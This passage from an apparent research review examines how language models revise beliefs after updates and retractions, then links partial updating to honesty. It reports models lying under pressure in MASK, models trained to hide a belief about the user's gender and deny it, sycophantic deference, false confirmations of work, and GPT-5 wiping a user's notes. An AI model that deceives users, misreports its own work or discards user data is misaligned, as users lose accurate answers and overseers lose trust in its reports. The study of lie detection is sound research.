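The jump on premise questions shows that GPT-4o-mini will contradict a user when CUPMEM flags the premise as outdated, so politeness does not always prevent a correction. GPT-4o-mini's plans improved much less and remained well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The gap between recognizing a change and acting on it is too wide to blame on strict grading, even though CUPMEM had already identified which facts were current. CUPMEM's search starts from what a question presupposes, and an open request for a plan presupposes very little, which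 may be why the plan so often did not reflect the right note. The same researchers created CUPMEM and STALE. CUPMEM's fixed categories suit the everyday facts in that benchmark, though the researchers chose them without using the test scenarios.

Jung and colleagues got their best result from the system that keeps a single file of notes, with Claude Opus 4.7 maintaining the file. Opus wrote each rule as a separate entry that began with "Contingency". When the user's tendinitis cleared up, it looked through these entries, applied them and wrote that the exercise routine was now yoga at Crysthene Pool. Where no rule supplied a new value, it removed the dependent facts and noted that the user should confirm them. Because the file then states the consequence directly, a model can answer a later question about it by copying from the file. Lampinen and colleagues had used much the same method for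 fine-tuning, where they had a model write out the inferences and then trained on them.

On 20 episodes, the change raised Cascade from 0% to 32% and Absence from 8% to 60%. It also raised the cost per episode about 23-fold, from 6.5 cents to $1.52. In three repeat runs with a newer model writing the answers, Cascade averaged 38% and Absence 43%. Opus also paraphrased and condensed the notes as it reorganized them, and exact recall fell from 95% to 60%.

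When GPT-5 kept the file, Absence rose to 28%, but the increase came from losing notes. In one episode, GPT-5 replaced 4,440 characters of notes with 236 characters about the latest news, deleting the user's commute along with nearly everything else. The assistant then said it didn't have the information, which happened to be correct. An Absence question alone can't distinguish an assistant that has withdrawn an outdated fact from one that has lost its notes. Unrelated questions can reveal the loss, and GPT-5's exact recall had fallen from 95% to 25%.

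Bao and colleagues question whether this rewriting is worthwhile. They built a simple system that searches the original conversations and never edits them. It scored highest among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons across four benchmarks. When they stopped Mem0 from changing or deleting its notes, its accuracy on a benchmark of long conversations rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. But few facts in that benchmark change, and on Cascade their simple system scored only about 4% with either model.

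DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 48% on Cascade with the full transcript, but at most 9% with any of the memory systems. A capable model may therefore do best with the unedited text when the history fits in the prompt. If the history is too long, the system must either retrieve the news about Portland when a request mentions only Monday's commute, or have already updated the stored commute when the news arrived.

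## Whether models revise correctly when a fact is withdrawn

An update can also remove too much, as when GPT-5 purged an assistant's notes. A complete update keeps every belief that still has support. Retracting a fact is a good test of this, because a conclusion that loses one reason often still has another.

Suppose a panel must choose one of three candidates, A, B and C, who scored 7, 9 and 5. The rule is to choose whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. B has priority, so the panel chooses B. Someone then withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice, but now because of the score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the same retraction would have made A the right choice.

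Retracting a statement is weaker than negating it. If a user tells Dana's assistant to disregard the message about Portland, the assistant no longer has that reason to think Dana lives there, but she still might. If the user says that Dana does not live in Portland, the assistant can rule it out. Write E₀ for the original facts and rules, R for the ones that someone withdraws, and f(E) for the answer that follows from E. The remaining evidence is

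E₁ = E₀ \ R

and the answer should stay the same if f(E₁) = f(E₀) and change otherwise.

Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, handle a withdrawn fact by recording the reasons for each belief and dropping a conclusion only when none of its reasons remain. A language model keeps no such record. The withdrawn sentence and the model's earlier answer both stay in its context, so it has to disregard the sentence and recheck the answer.

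### Ten models and four tasks

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A model first answered a question. The researchers then told it to withdraw one or more statements and asked the same question again, with the whole conversation still in the context. They used four tasks:

- SimplePriority is the choice between three candidates.
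- bAbI asks where a person is, given reports of people's movements. If Mary went to the kitchen and then the garden, withdrawing the second report puts her back in the kitchen.
- FOLIO asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a few premises in ordinary English.
- ProofWriter asks the same about artificial facts and rules, such as "Kind people are quiet".

Each task had 500 base test cases, each with one version in which the answer should stay the same and one in which it should change.

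| % correct, average of ten models | First answer | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

In SimplePriority, the models on average gave up B in more than half of the cases where it was still the right choice, and in nearly all of the cases where it no longer was. A model that updated only the stated fact would have kept choosing B, scoring 100% when the answer should stay and 0% when it should change. The retraction clearly affected more than the withdrawn sentence, which is evidence against the local view, at least when the retraction comes right before the question.

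The ten models averaged 46.7%, but five scored below 30% and the other five above 60%. Scores ranged from 0.2% for OLMo-3 7B to 97.8% for Qwen3-32B. OLMo-3 7B got 98.9% right when the answer should change, so it was not guessing. Its scores are what we would expect if it ruled out B and then correctly chose the better of the other two options.

Larger models also had this problem on the logic tasks. On FOLIO, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 82.2% on the first question to 40.8% when the answer should have stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B, which did well on SimplePriority, fell from 83.4% to 16.4%.

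High scores on the FOLIO and ProofWriter cases where the answer should change are less impressive than they look, because a model could get all of them right by answering "Unknown" after every retraction. Gemma 3 12B came close to doing this on FOLIO, where it scored 97.0% when the answer should change and 12.2% when it should stay the same, after getting only 54.8% of the first questions right. The low ProofWriter scores are partly due to the difficulty of the questions, since the models also got nearly half of the first questions wrong.

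### What the models wrote

In the columns with reasoning, the model gave a brief reason before its answer. This helped most when the answer should stay the same, and on bAbI it removed the gap between those cases and the ones where the answer should change. On the SimplePriority cases where the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1% to 97.5% with reasoning, but Mistral 7B reached only 9.0%.

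The models' written reasons show how some of the errors arise. In one case, candidate S scored 837, X 774 and U 701. After S's priority was withdrawn, Gemma 3 27B correctly stated that the highest score should now decide, but then left S out of the comparison and wrote that "X has the highest score at 774". Candidates who leave a contest are also said to "withdraw", so the wording may have encouraged this mistake, though it can't explain the similar results on FOLIO.

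A ProofWriter case shows two other errors. The original facts included "The bald eagle is blue" and "The bald eagle is big", and one rule said that if the eagle is big, it is blue. When Park and colleagues withdrew only the first fact and two irrelevant rules, the eagle was still blue by inference. They printed the reasons five models gave for this case, and all five missed the inference. When they withdrew the rule as well, the right answer was "Unknown". Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could not be derived but answered "False", treating a retraction as a negation. The researchers picked these cases because many models got them wrong, so the cases don't show how common the errors are.

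### Instructions and training

To see whether explaining retractions would help, Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of the models, including "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." When the models answered without written reasoning, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the staying cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful and accurate. On SimplePriority, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the benefit there may have come from prompting the model to take care.

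Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained the five models on each task separately, using 500 examples per task (1,000 for SimplePriority).

| Average gain from fine-tuning, in points | Should stay | Should change |
|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority, trained on the same task | 44.5 | 9.2 |
| bAbI, trained on the same task | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| FOLIO, trained on the same task | 36.1 | 2.3 |
| ProofWriter, trained on the same task | 53.2 | 33.7 |
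| bAbI, trained on SimplePriority | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| FOLIO, trained on SimplePriority | 6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter, trained on SimplePriority | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Some of these gains probably have little to do with revision. Before training, Gemma 3 4B answered 34.8% of the first ProofWriter questions correctly. After training, it got 76.6% of the staying cases right, so it must have improved at the puzzles themselves or learned patterns in how the researchers built them. The weak transfer to FOLIO also suggests this, because learning to recheck the remaining evidence should have helped there, and learning to compare three scores would not have.

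### Updating after an added premise

Older results lean in the opposite direction. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, built a test called Belief-R from a psychology experiment by Ruth Byrne. The test first gives a model two premises, that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. The correct answer is that she will study late. The test then adds a third premise. "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library" suggests that her plan depends on the opening hours, so the correct answer becomes that she may or may not study late. A premise about having textbooks to read only gives her another reason to go, so the original answer should stand.

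GPT-4 Turbo kept its conclusion in 86.7% of the cases where it should have, but changed it in only 16.8% of the cases where it should have. Llama 3 70B scored 92.1% and 11.0%. Mixtral 8x22B correctly changed its conclusion more often, at 35.4%, but correctly kept it only 36.6% of the time. Wilie and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between updating and maintaining beliefs. The models' answers also hardly distinguished premises that should change a conclusion from those that should not. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 51.7% across the two kinds, and a model that never changed its conclusion would average 50%. Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference.

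However, Belief-R is weak evidence that models fail to revise when they should, because their answers may have been right. Belief-R asks what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true. In standard logic, adding a premise can never cancel a valid conclusion, so the woman still studies late whatever the library's hours. The answer key follows the majority of five human annotators, and the researchers discarded about a third of the questions because fewer than four annotators agreed. A model that applied the literal meaning of "necessarily" would keep every conclusion and fail every case that called for an update.

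In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) made small edits to problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter and also found inertia. On a subset of only 30 episodes, Qwen3-4B answered 65% of the original problems correctly and 45% of the edited ones, and it kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where the answer should have changed. Park and colleagues tested the same model, and it got 91.0% of the changing cases right on FOLIO and 15.4% on ProofWriter. Whether a model seems too slow or too quick to change its answers evidently depends a great deal on the task.

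Some tests cannot detect when a model revises too much. In *ReviseQA* (2025), Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add or remove facts and rules over several turns and report that models often lose logical consistency. But according to Park and colleagues, ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change. The test would therefore not penalize a model that dropped its answer after every removal.

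### The AGM postulates as a test

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven frontier models for both kinds of error, using 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM postulates. The table applies the main postulates to Dana.

| Postulate | What it asks of Dana's assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept that Dana lives in Portland | Mostly met |
| Consistency | Stop believing that she lives in Seattle | Mostly met |
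| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond the move and what it implies together with the old beliefs | Systematic violations |
| Preservation | Keep unrelated beliefs, such as her job title | Systematic violations |

The benchmark also includes Vacuity and Extensionality. Models mostly met the two postulates that a direct question, or one about the old address, would check, but they made errors in what else they changed.

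*AGM-Bench* describes Preservation as keeping unrelated beliefs stable. This is stricter than the classic postulates, which would allow an assistant to forget Dana's job title when it learns that she has moved.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for repeated revision. Under one of them, earlier news should make no difference to the result if later news implies it. An assistant that is told that Dana has moved to Oregon, and then that she has moved to Portland, Oregon, should end up with the same beliefs as one that was told only the second fact. Under repeated revision, the models both kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

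### Stay, update or ignore

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built BeliefTrack, a benchmark that includes retractions and other messages that might lead a model to change its answer, such as redundant evidence and irrelevant remarks. In one of its two tasks, the model has to work out a hidden rule for groups of three numbers. It sees examples labelled "yes" or "no" and lists every candidate rule that still fits. In the other, it lists the faults that could explain the readings from an electrical circuit.

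Suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers go up" and "the sum is more than 10". The numbers 3, 8, 1 have the label "no". They sum to 12, so this rules out the second candidate. BeliefTrack distinguishes three failures:

- Failed Stay: the model sees 4, 5, 6 with the label "yes", which fits the surviving rule and adds nothing, but its list is wrong.
- Failed Update: a correction changes the label of 3, 8, 1 to "yes". The model should bring back the rule about the sum and drop the one about numbers going up, but it doesn't.
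- Failed Isolation: the model gives the right list without an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority, and the wrong list with it.

| Qwen3.5-9B, % of cases failed (rules / circuits) | Stay | Update | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 47 / 43 | 60 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| Prompt that explains the procedure | 49 / 47 | 69 / 63.5 | 81 / 81 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same task | 6 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 19 / 16 |
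| Reinforcement learning on the other task | 31 / 20 | 34 / 21 | 42 / 35 |

The failure rates are high partly because of the scoring. Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as failed if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a failure rate of about 19% per run would be enough to fail 47% of cases. A case can also count as a Failed Stay when the model's list was already wrong before the redundant evidence arrived, so some of these failures are ordinary reasoning errors. In a pilot study with larger models and irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2 made errors in 20.0% of 135 cases and Qwen3.5-Plus in 46.7%.

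The training rewarded the model for the overlap between its list Ŝ and the correct list S\*:

reward = |Ŝ ∩ S\*| / |Ŝ ∪ S\*|

A model that listed both rules when only one fitted would receive 1/2. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and the older Qwen2.5-7B this way, and failure rates fell by 70.9% on average. The average reduction was about 87% on the task used for training and about 55% on the other task.

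Even 55% is much better transfer than Park and colleagues got from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may teach a more general habit than training on correct answers. But BeliefTrack's two tasks have the same form, since both require finding the candidates consistent with the evidence. Choosing a candidate by score, in contrast, has little in common with solving a FOLIO problem. The training data contained no irrelevant remarks, yet the models also became better at ignoring them, which suggests that they learned something about what counts as evidence.

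Xu and colleagues also stopped models partway through and asked them to rank the candidates. After a correction, a candidate that should have come back often stayed near the bottom of the ranking, which looks like inertia. In some other cases, the model ranked the right candidate first but left it out of its list.

### Cancelling a suggestion

In conversation, people often take back things they only suggested. "Dana has signed a lease in Portland" suggests that she is moving there, and adding "It's for her brother" removes that suggestion without contradicting the first sentence. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature and its removal a cancellation.

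In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures and cancellations. In one, a speaker says that some places "nail them for tax", which suggests that not all do, then cancels this by adding, "I think they all do that now." The researchers checked whether a model considered the suggestion more likely true than false, and whether the model lowered that probability after the cancellation. Models came fairly close to people on many of the simpler items. The 50 items from real telephone conversations were the hardest.

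| % of 50 natural items | Recognized the suggestion | Probability fell after cancellation | Both | Both, as a share of those recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 92 | 72 | 92 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 42 | 84 | 40 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 44 | 36 | 34 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 38 | 28 | 64 |

Qwen3-32B's combined score of 40% is far below the human 72%, but its main difficulty was understanding the first remark. Once it had recognized the suggestion, it handled cancellation about as well as people did (last column). GPT-5.4, however, seems to have kept some suggestions after they were cancelled.

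Its 38% in the second column is harder to interpret because the researchers estimated its probabilities from ten sampled answers. If all ten rejected the suggestion before the cancellation, the estimate was already zero and could not fall. The researchers could read Qwen3-32B's probabilities directly, which avoids this problem.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. GPT-5.4 passed 96% of the natural items when the second remark was irrelevant, but only about 30% when it cancelled the suggestion. The cancellation test is harder, though, because a model had to recognize the suggestion and then revise its estimate. When the remark was irrelevant, a model passed if its estimate stayed on the same side of 50%, even if it had never recognized the suggestion.

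### Inertia, over-reaction or a request for a new answer

Three tendencies could produce these errors. A model with inertia keeps its answer regardless of new information. A model that over-reacts drops a conclusion as soon as it loses any of its support. A third kind of model treats any correction as evidence that its answer was wrong and gives a different one.

The third habit fits the explicit retractions best. On FOLIO, the cases where the answer should stay the same include retractions of premises that had no bearing on the conclusion. In one case, the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo according to the premises, and the model had to judge the claim that they were not. When the researchers withdrew the premise that the summer Olympics are a sporting event, Llama 3.1 8B changed its correct answer of "False" to "Unknown". Over-reaction can't explain this, because the conclusion had lost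 no support. The same habit would make OLMo-3 7B choose the best candidate other than B.

The studies may disagree partly because they differed in how clearly they signalled a correction. Park and colleagues told the models to withdraw something and immediately repeated the question, which in conversation often implies that the first answer no longer holds. Belief-R's third premise is not presented as a correction, and models mostly kept their answers after reading it. In STALE's long histories, models also kept old facts after news that never mentioned them. The cancelling remarks are an exception, because most models usually lowered the probability of a suggestion after one. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models and tasks also differed.

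Two results fit less well with the idea that models look for an answer different from their first one. If they did, hiding the first answer should help, but when Park and colleagues blocked attention to it from the last position of the prompt, accuracy on the SimplePriority cases where the answer should stay the same rose by only 0.9 points on average. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the model could still have picked up its old answer through other positions. The bAbI results are a bigger problem, because accuracy fell further when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. Some of those errors may have been "Unknown", which the task allowed, rather than the old location, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two.

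A single experiment could separate the three habits by varying what happens between the first answer and the repeated question.

| Before the question is repeated | Inertia | Over-reaction | Search for a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retract an irrelevant statement | Keeps answer | Keeps answer | Changes answer |
| Retract one of two sufficient reasons | Keeps answer | Changes answer | Changes answer |
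| Retract the only reason | Keeps answer | Changes answer | Changes answer |

The experiment would also need a control in which the researcher repeats the question without retracting anything, to check whether repetition alone makes models change their answers. Park and colleagues ran a similar control when they asked models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. The models said yes at most 4% of the time on average without a retraction, and more often with one, so the retraction seems to affect their answers more than the second question does. A model that gives way when a user pushes back without new evidence may also look as if it is revising its beliefs when it is only being agreeable.

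## What partial updating means for honesty and trust

An assistant that says Dana lives in Portland and then plans her Monday drive from Seattle has contradicted itself, but it may not have been dishonest. Researchers usually define honesty as agreement between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes, so an honest speaker can still be wrong.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. In this test, a model lies if it states something other than what it believes and intends someone to accept the statement. It is inaccurate if what it believes is false.

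Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK concerns one claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the claim. The researchers also ask about the claim three times in neutral terms and, if it is a yes/no claim, add two indirect questions. They treat these answers as the model's belief if they all agree. Otherwise, they record "no belief" and don't count the model's response to the pressure prompt as a lie.

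Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that measured only accuracy would have ranked many of these models in the wrong order for honesty.

### How MASK's standard applies to Dana

Ren and colleagues explain belief with an example similar to Dana's commute. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked, and should give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital. An assistant that says Dana lives in Portland but plans the commute from Seattle fails this test. Under MASK's rule, it has no belief about where Dana lives, so neither answer can be a lie.

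Without that rule, it would be unclear which answer to call the lie. The Seattle plan misrepresents the model's belief if the direct answer reveals what the model believes. But philosophers who give weight to action might say that the plan reveals the belief. In that case, the model misrepresents its belief when it says "Dana lives in Portland", even though the statement is true.

In one of MASK's six categories, the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), this category has no belief questions, because the prompt already contains the facts. The scoring therefore assumes that the model believes those facts. That is fairly safe when the prompt is short and the fact is prominent. In a history as long as those in STALE, a model could overlook the relevant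 message, and the scoring could count its mistaken answer as a lie.

Ren and colleagues also left out pressure prompts that cite new evidence, since these might change the model's belief. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means MASK provides little information about how honest a model is just after it learns something.

### Each answer may match what the model computed

One defense of the assistant is that it made a mistake but didn't lie, because each answer matched what it had worked out for that question. It used the message about the move when asked for Dana's address, but relied on her old appointments when asked for a plan.

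Some researchers who study deception accept part of this defense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can change a model's beliefs instead of making it lie, so a model that contradicts what it said in another context may be honest in both. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows, in the context where it makes the statement, that it is false. They note that some earlier studies required only that the model believe the opposite in some context.

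Dana's assistant gave both answers in one conversation, with the message about Portland available each time. Both answers can therefore be called honest only if belief is defined so narrowly that a model can believe one thing for one question and another for the next. That definition would excuse any lie, because a liar's false answer also comes from something the liar worked out for that question. Honesty depends on whether the contrary fact was active in the model's computation while it wrote the plan.

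A chain of thought can provide evidence that a model is hiding a belief. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained versions of two Qwen models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to hide that belief. When a user asked one of them to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and did so. This is the reverse of a partial update, because the model used the fact in its translation but denied knowing it.

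The researchers checked whether the belief extended beyond the training examples by giving the models new tasks where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The model based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended gender in 78% of cases, and the one based on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. Even a model that holds the belief shouldn't be expected to score 100%, because it can often complete such a task without assuming a gender. The researchers judged whether a model held the belief at all by whether it acted on it, and Dana's assistant would do badly on that test.

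If the assistant noted the move to Portland in its chain of thought and still planned from Seattle, it would be hard to call the error an honest mistake. An honest mistake would be much more likely if the chain of thought never mentioned the move. Neither observation would be conclusive, because a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A probe would not settle the matter either, because the factuality readings in Gemma changed so readily with the topic of conversation.

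### "I have taken that into account"

Suppose the user asks whether the plan allows for Dana's move, and the assistant replies, "Yes, I have taken that into account." If the plan starts in Seattle, this claim about the assistant's own work is false. It is a lie only if the assistant knows it is false, and language models can be poor at judging what they have done. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was unreliable at introspection. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked, "Did you just lie?" GPT-4o did better in MASK, where its account of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time after a follow-up prompt meant to remove the pressure to lie.

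When an assistant says "I'll take that into account" before writing a plan, it is making a promise, and it may have no way of knowing whether it will keep it. Once the plan is written, it is in the assistant's context, so the assistant can check whether it did. A person who vouched for a plan without looking at it would be careless, even if they sincerely thought it was right. A standard of honesty that compares only statements with beliefs misses this carelessness, which may be the most common fault in an assistant's confirmations.

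In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues give the most direct evidence that what a model says and what it does can change by different amounts. They asked models to take sides on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, had each model debate a model from another company for ten rounds, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which their actions implied a view, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. GPT-5-mini judged which view each action implied. In other conditions, one model tried to persuade the other, or a model read or researched political material and answered questions about politics.

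| % that changed (stated view / behavior) | Debate | Persuasion with information | In-depth reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

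After the debates, GPT-5 had changed its stated view 54.7% of the time and its behavior 40.6% of the time, which is consistent with it sometimes announcing a change of mind without acting on it. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behavior more often (40.0%) than its stated view (24.9%), so its stated views understated how much it had changed. In the persuasion experiments, both models' stated views changed within the first few rounds, while their behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. A model's stated view early in a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior at that point.

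These experiments differ from the example of Dana's move because a moral dilemma has no correct update. The percentages are also averages, so they don't show whether a model's words and actions changed on the same topics. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each political question, the shifts did not consistently shrink, so the models may have been responding to the general slant of the text rather than to the information in it.

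### Agreeing to please the user

The assistant might also have said "Portland" only because the user seemed to want that answer. Researchers call this sycophancy, an excessive tendency to go along with what users believe or prefer. If sycophancy explained partial updates, the direct answer would be insincere and the Seattle plan would reflect the model's actual belief.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models that adopt a user's false claim do so to win the user's approval. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that these models had answered correctly, and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. The sentence attributed that answer to the user in some prompts, and to a friend, a professor,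 a textbook or a lookup tool in others.

The models followed false claims from all these sources, but followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also adopted a claim more often when its source was described as having a better record (20%, 50% or 90% correct). When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. However, an unsupported claim from the user moved models more than the same claim from a friend or another third party.

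In another experiment, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. The models had not ignored what they were told. They answered questions about who would see the answer, and the researchers also gave them a side task in which one option earned points only if the user received the message.

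This is good evidence that the models don't just flatter whoever is watching, but training on human ratings could still have given them a habit of deferring to users that persists when no user is present. In both conditions, the researchers also told the models that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have weakened any tendency to please users.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models deferred to users less and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85%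 when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

The same connection appears between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 also adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. A user who chose an assistant because it seemed less sycophantic could end up with one that often ignores new information from reliable sources.

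In Dana's case, a wish to please is an unlikely explanation. The user is normally a good authority on where Dana lives, so accepting the news is reasonable. The user would also prefer a plan that started in the right city. Researchers could test this explanation by delivering the news in a lease or an email from Dana instead of the user's message. If the plan still started in Seattle, deference to the user could not be the cause. Shapira and colleagues scored only the direct answers, so their results don't show whether a model applies a fact less widely when it accepts it from a user than from a textbook.

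### False alarms in lie detection

Asking follow-up questions and looking for contradictions is an old way to catch a liar, and researchers have adapted it to language models. Partial updates produce contradictions even when the model isn't lying, so a lie detector that uses this method could raise many false alarms.

Suppose that one conversation in 100 contains a lie, and that cross-questioning reveals a contradiction in 90% of those. Suppose also that partial updates cause contradictions in 10% of the honest conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, cross-questioning will then flag 90 that contain a lie and 990 that don't, so 11 of every 12 flags will be false.

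The risk is clearest in a test by Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. Their prompts list facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", along with rules saying that contact passes along a chain and that any link not on the list does not exist. The model has to answer in one word whether the first person can reach the last. In some chains a link is missing, so the answer is no, and the researchers then ask about a shorter stretch that spans the same gap. If the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, they count this as deceptive behavior, on the theory that the easy question reveals what the model believes:

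δ = P(long question wrong and short question right)

A partial update has exactly this form. The model has the fact and uses it in a simple inference, but not in a longer one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that was merely guessing on hard questions could also score high on δ, so they add a second measure that compares complete chains with broken ones:

ρ = log [P(yes | complete chain) / P(no | broken chain)]

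Random guessing gives a ρ of 0. The researchers interpret a strong lean in either direction as a sign of a hidden goal, and a high score on both measures as strong evidence of deception. They also ask each question in a reversed form to cancel any preference for "yes" or "no".

This controls for guessing but not for a consistent mistake. Imagine a model that loses track of long chains and assumes that they connect, so it says "yes" 90% of the time whether or not a link is missing. Its ρ is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If it gets the short question right 80% of the time, regardless of its answer to the long one, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both scores are high, even though the model isn't hiding anything. Reversing the question doesn't help, because the model still assumes that the chain connects, however the question is worded.

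In the 16 models Wu and colleagues tested, the scores generally rose as the chains got longer. The inconsistencies appeared with 5 people in phi-4, a weaker model, and with 20 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. We would expect this pattern if weaker models lose track sooner, and ordinary reasoning errors explain it at least as well as deceit does.

Other studies avoid the problem to varying degrees. *LM vs LM* (2023) has one model cross-examine another but treats a contradiction as a sign of factual error, which is a safer conclusion. MASK excludes inconsistent beliefs, but not when they concern facts in the prompt. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks more generally for often treating a lack of knowledge as deception.

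Pacchiardi and colleagues detect lies without looking for contradictions. After a suspect statement, they ask the model 48 fixed, unrelated yes/no questions, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", and a classifier judges from the answers whether the model has just lied. To control for ignorance, they tested lying only on questions that the model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt. When they replaced a truthful model's answers with wrong ones, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying, so it would probably not mistake a Seattle plan for a lie. However, when the prompt supplied the fact, they treated any other answer as an unambiguous lie. That is reasonable when the fact is next to the question and the model has instructions to lie, but not when the fact comes from a message sent months ago.

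This method also misses many lies. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest statements. The unrelated questions scored 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50, which is chance, on models that had learned to lie in training. A new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" scored 0.65, and a language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82.

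The last score partly reflects how Cooney and colleagues built the test. They discarded any training example in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This protects against partial updates better than anything else in these studies, because the model's reasoning contains the contrary fact when it makes the false statement. But it favors a detector that reads the reasoning, and it leaves out lies that the reasoning would not reveal. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

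### What a confirmation is worth

Most users care more about whether Monday's plan will be right than about whether the assistant lied. The assistant's word is weak evidence that the plan will be right, because it would probably give the same confirmation if the plan were wrong. In STALE, models often recognized that a fact was out of date and then planned as if it weren't. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, models bet against their own stated forecasts.

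Suppose the user is 70% sure that the plan will reflect Dana's move. If the assistant says "Got it, Dana is in Portland now" in 98% of the cases where the plan will be right and 90% of the cases where it will be wrong, hearing this should raise the user's confidence only to about 72%. A question is more informative if the assistant often gets it wrong when the plan will be wrong. If the assistant answered such a question correctly in 95% of the cases where the plan will be right and 40% of the cases where it will be wrong, a correct answer would raise the user's confidence to about 85%.

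Four checks follow from the research on partial updates.

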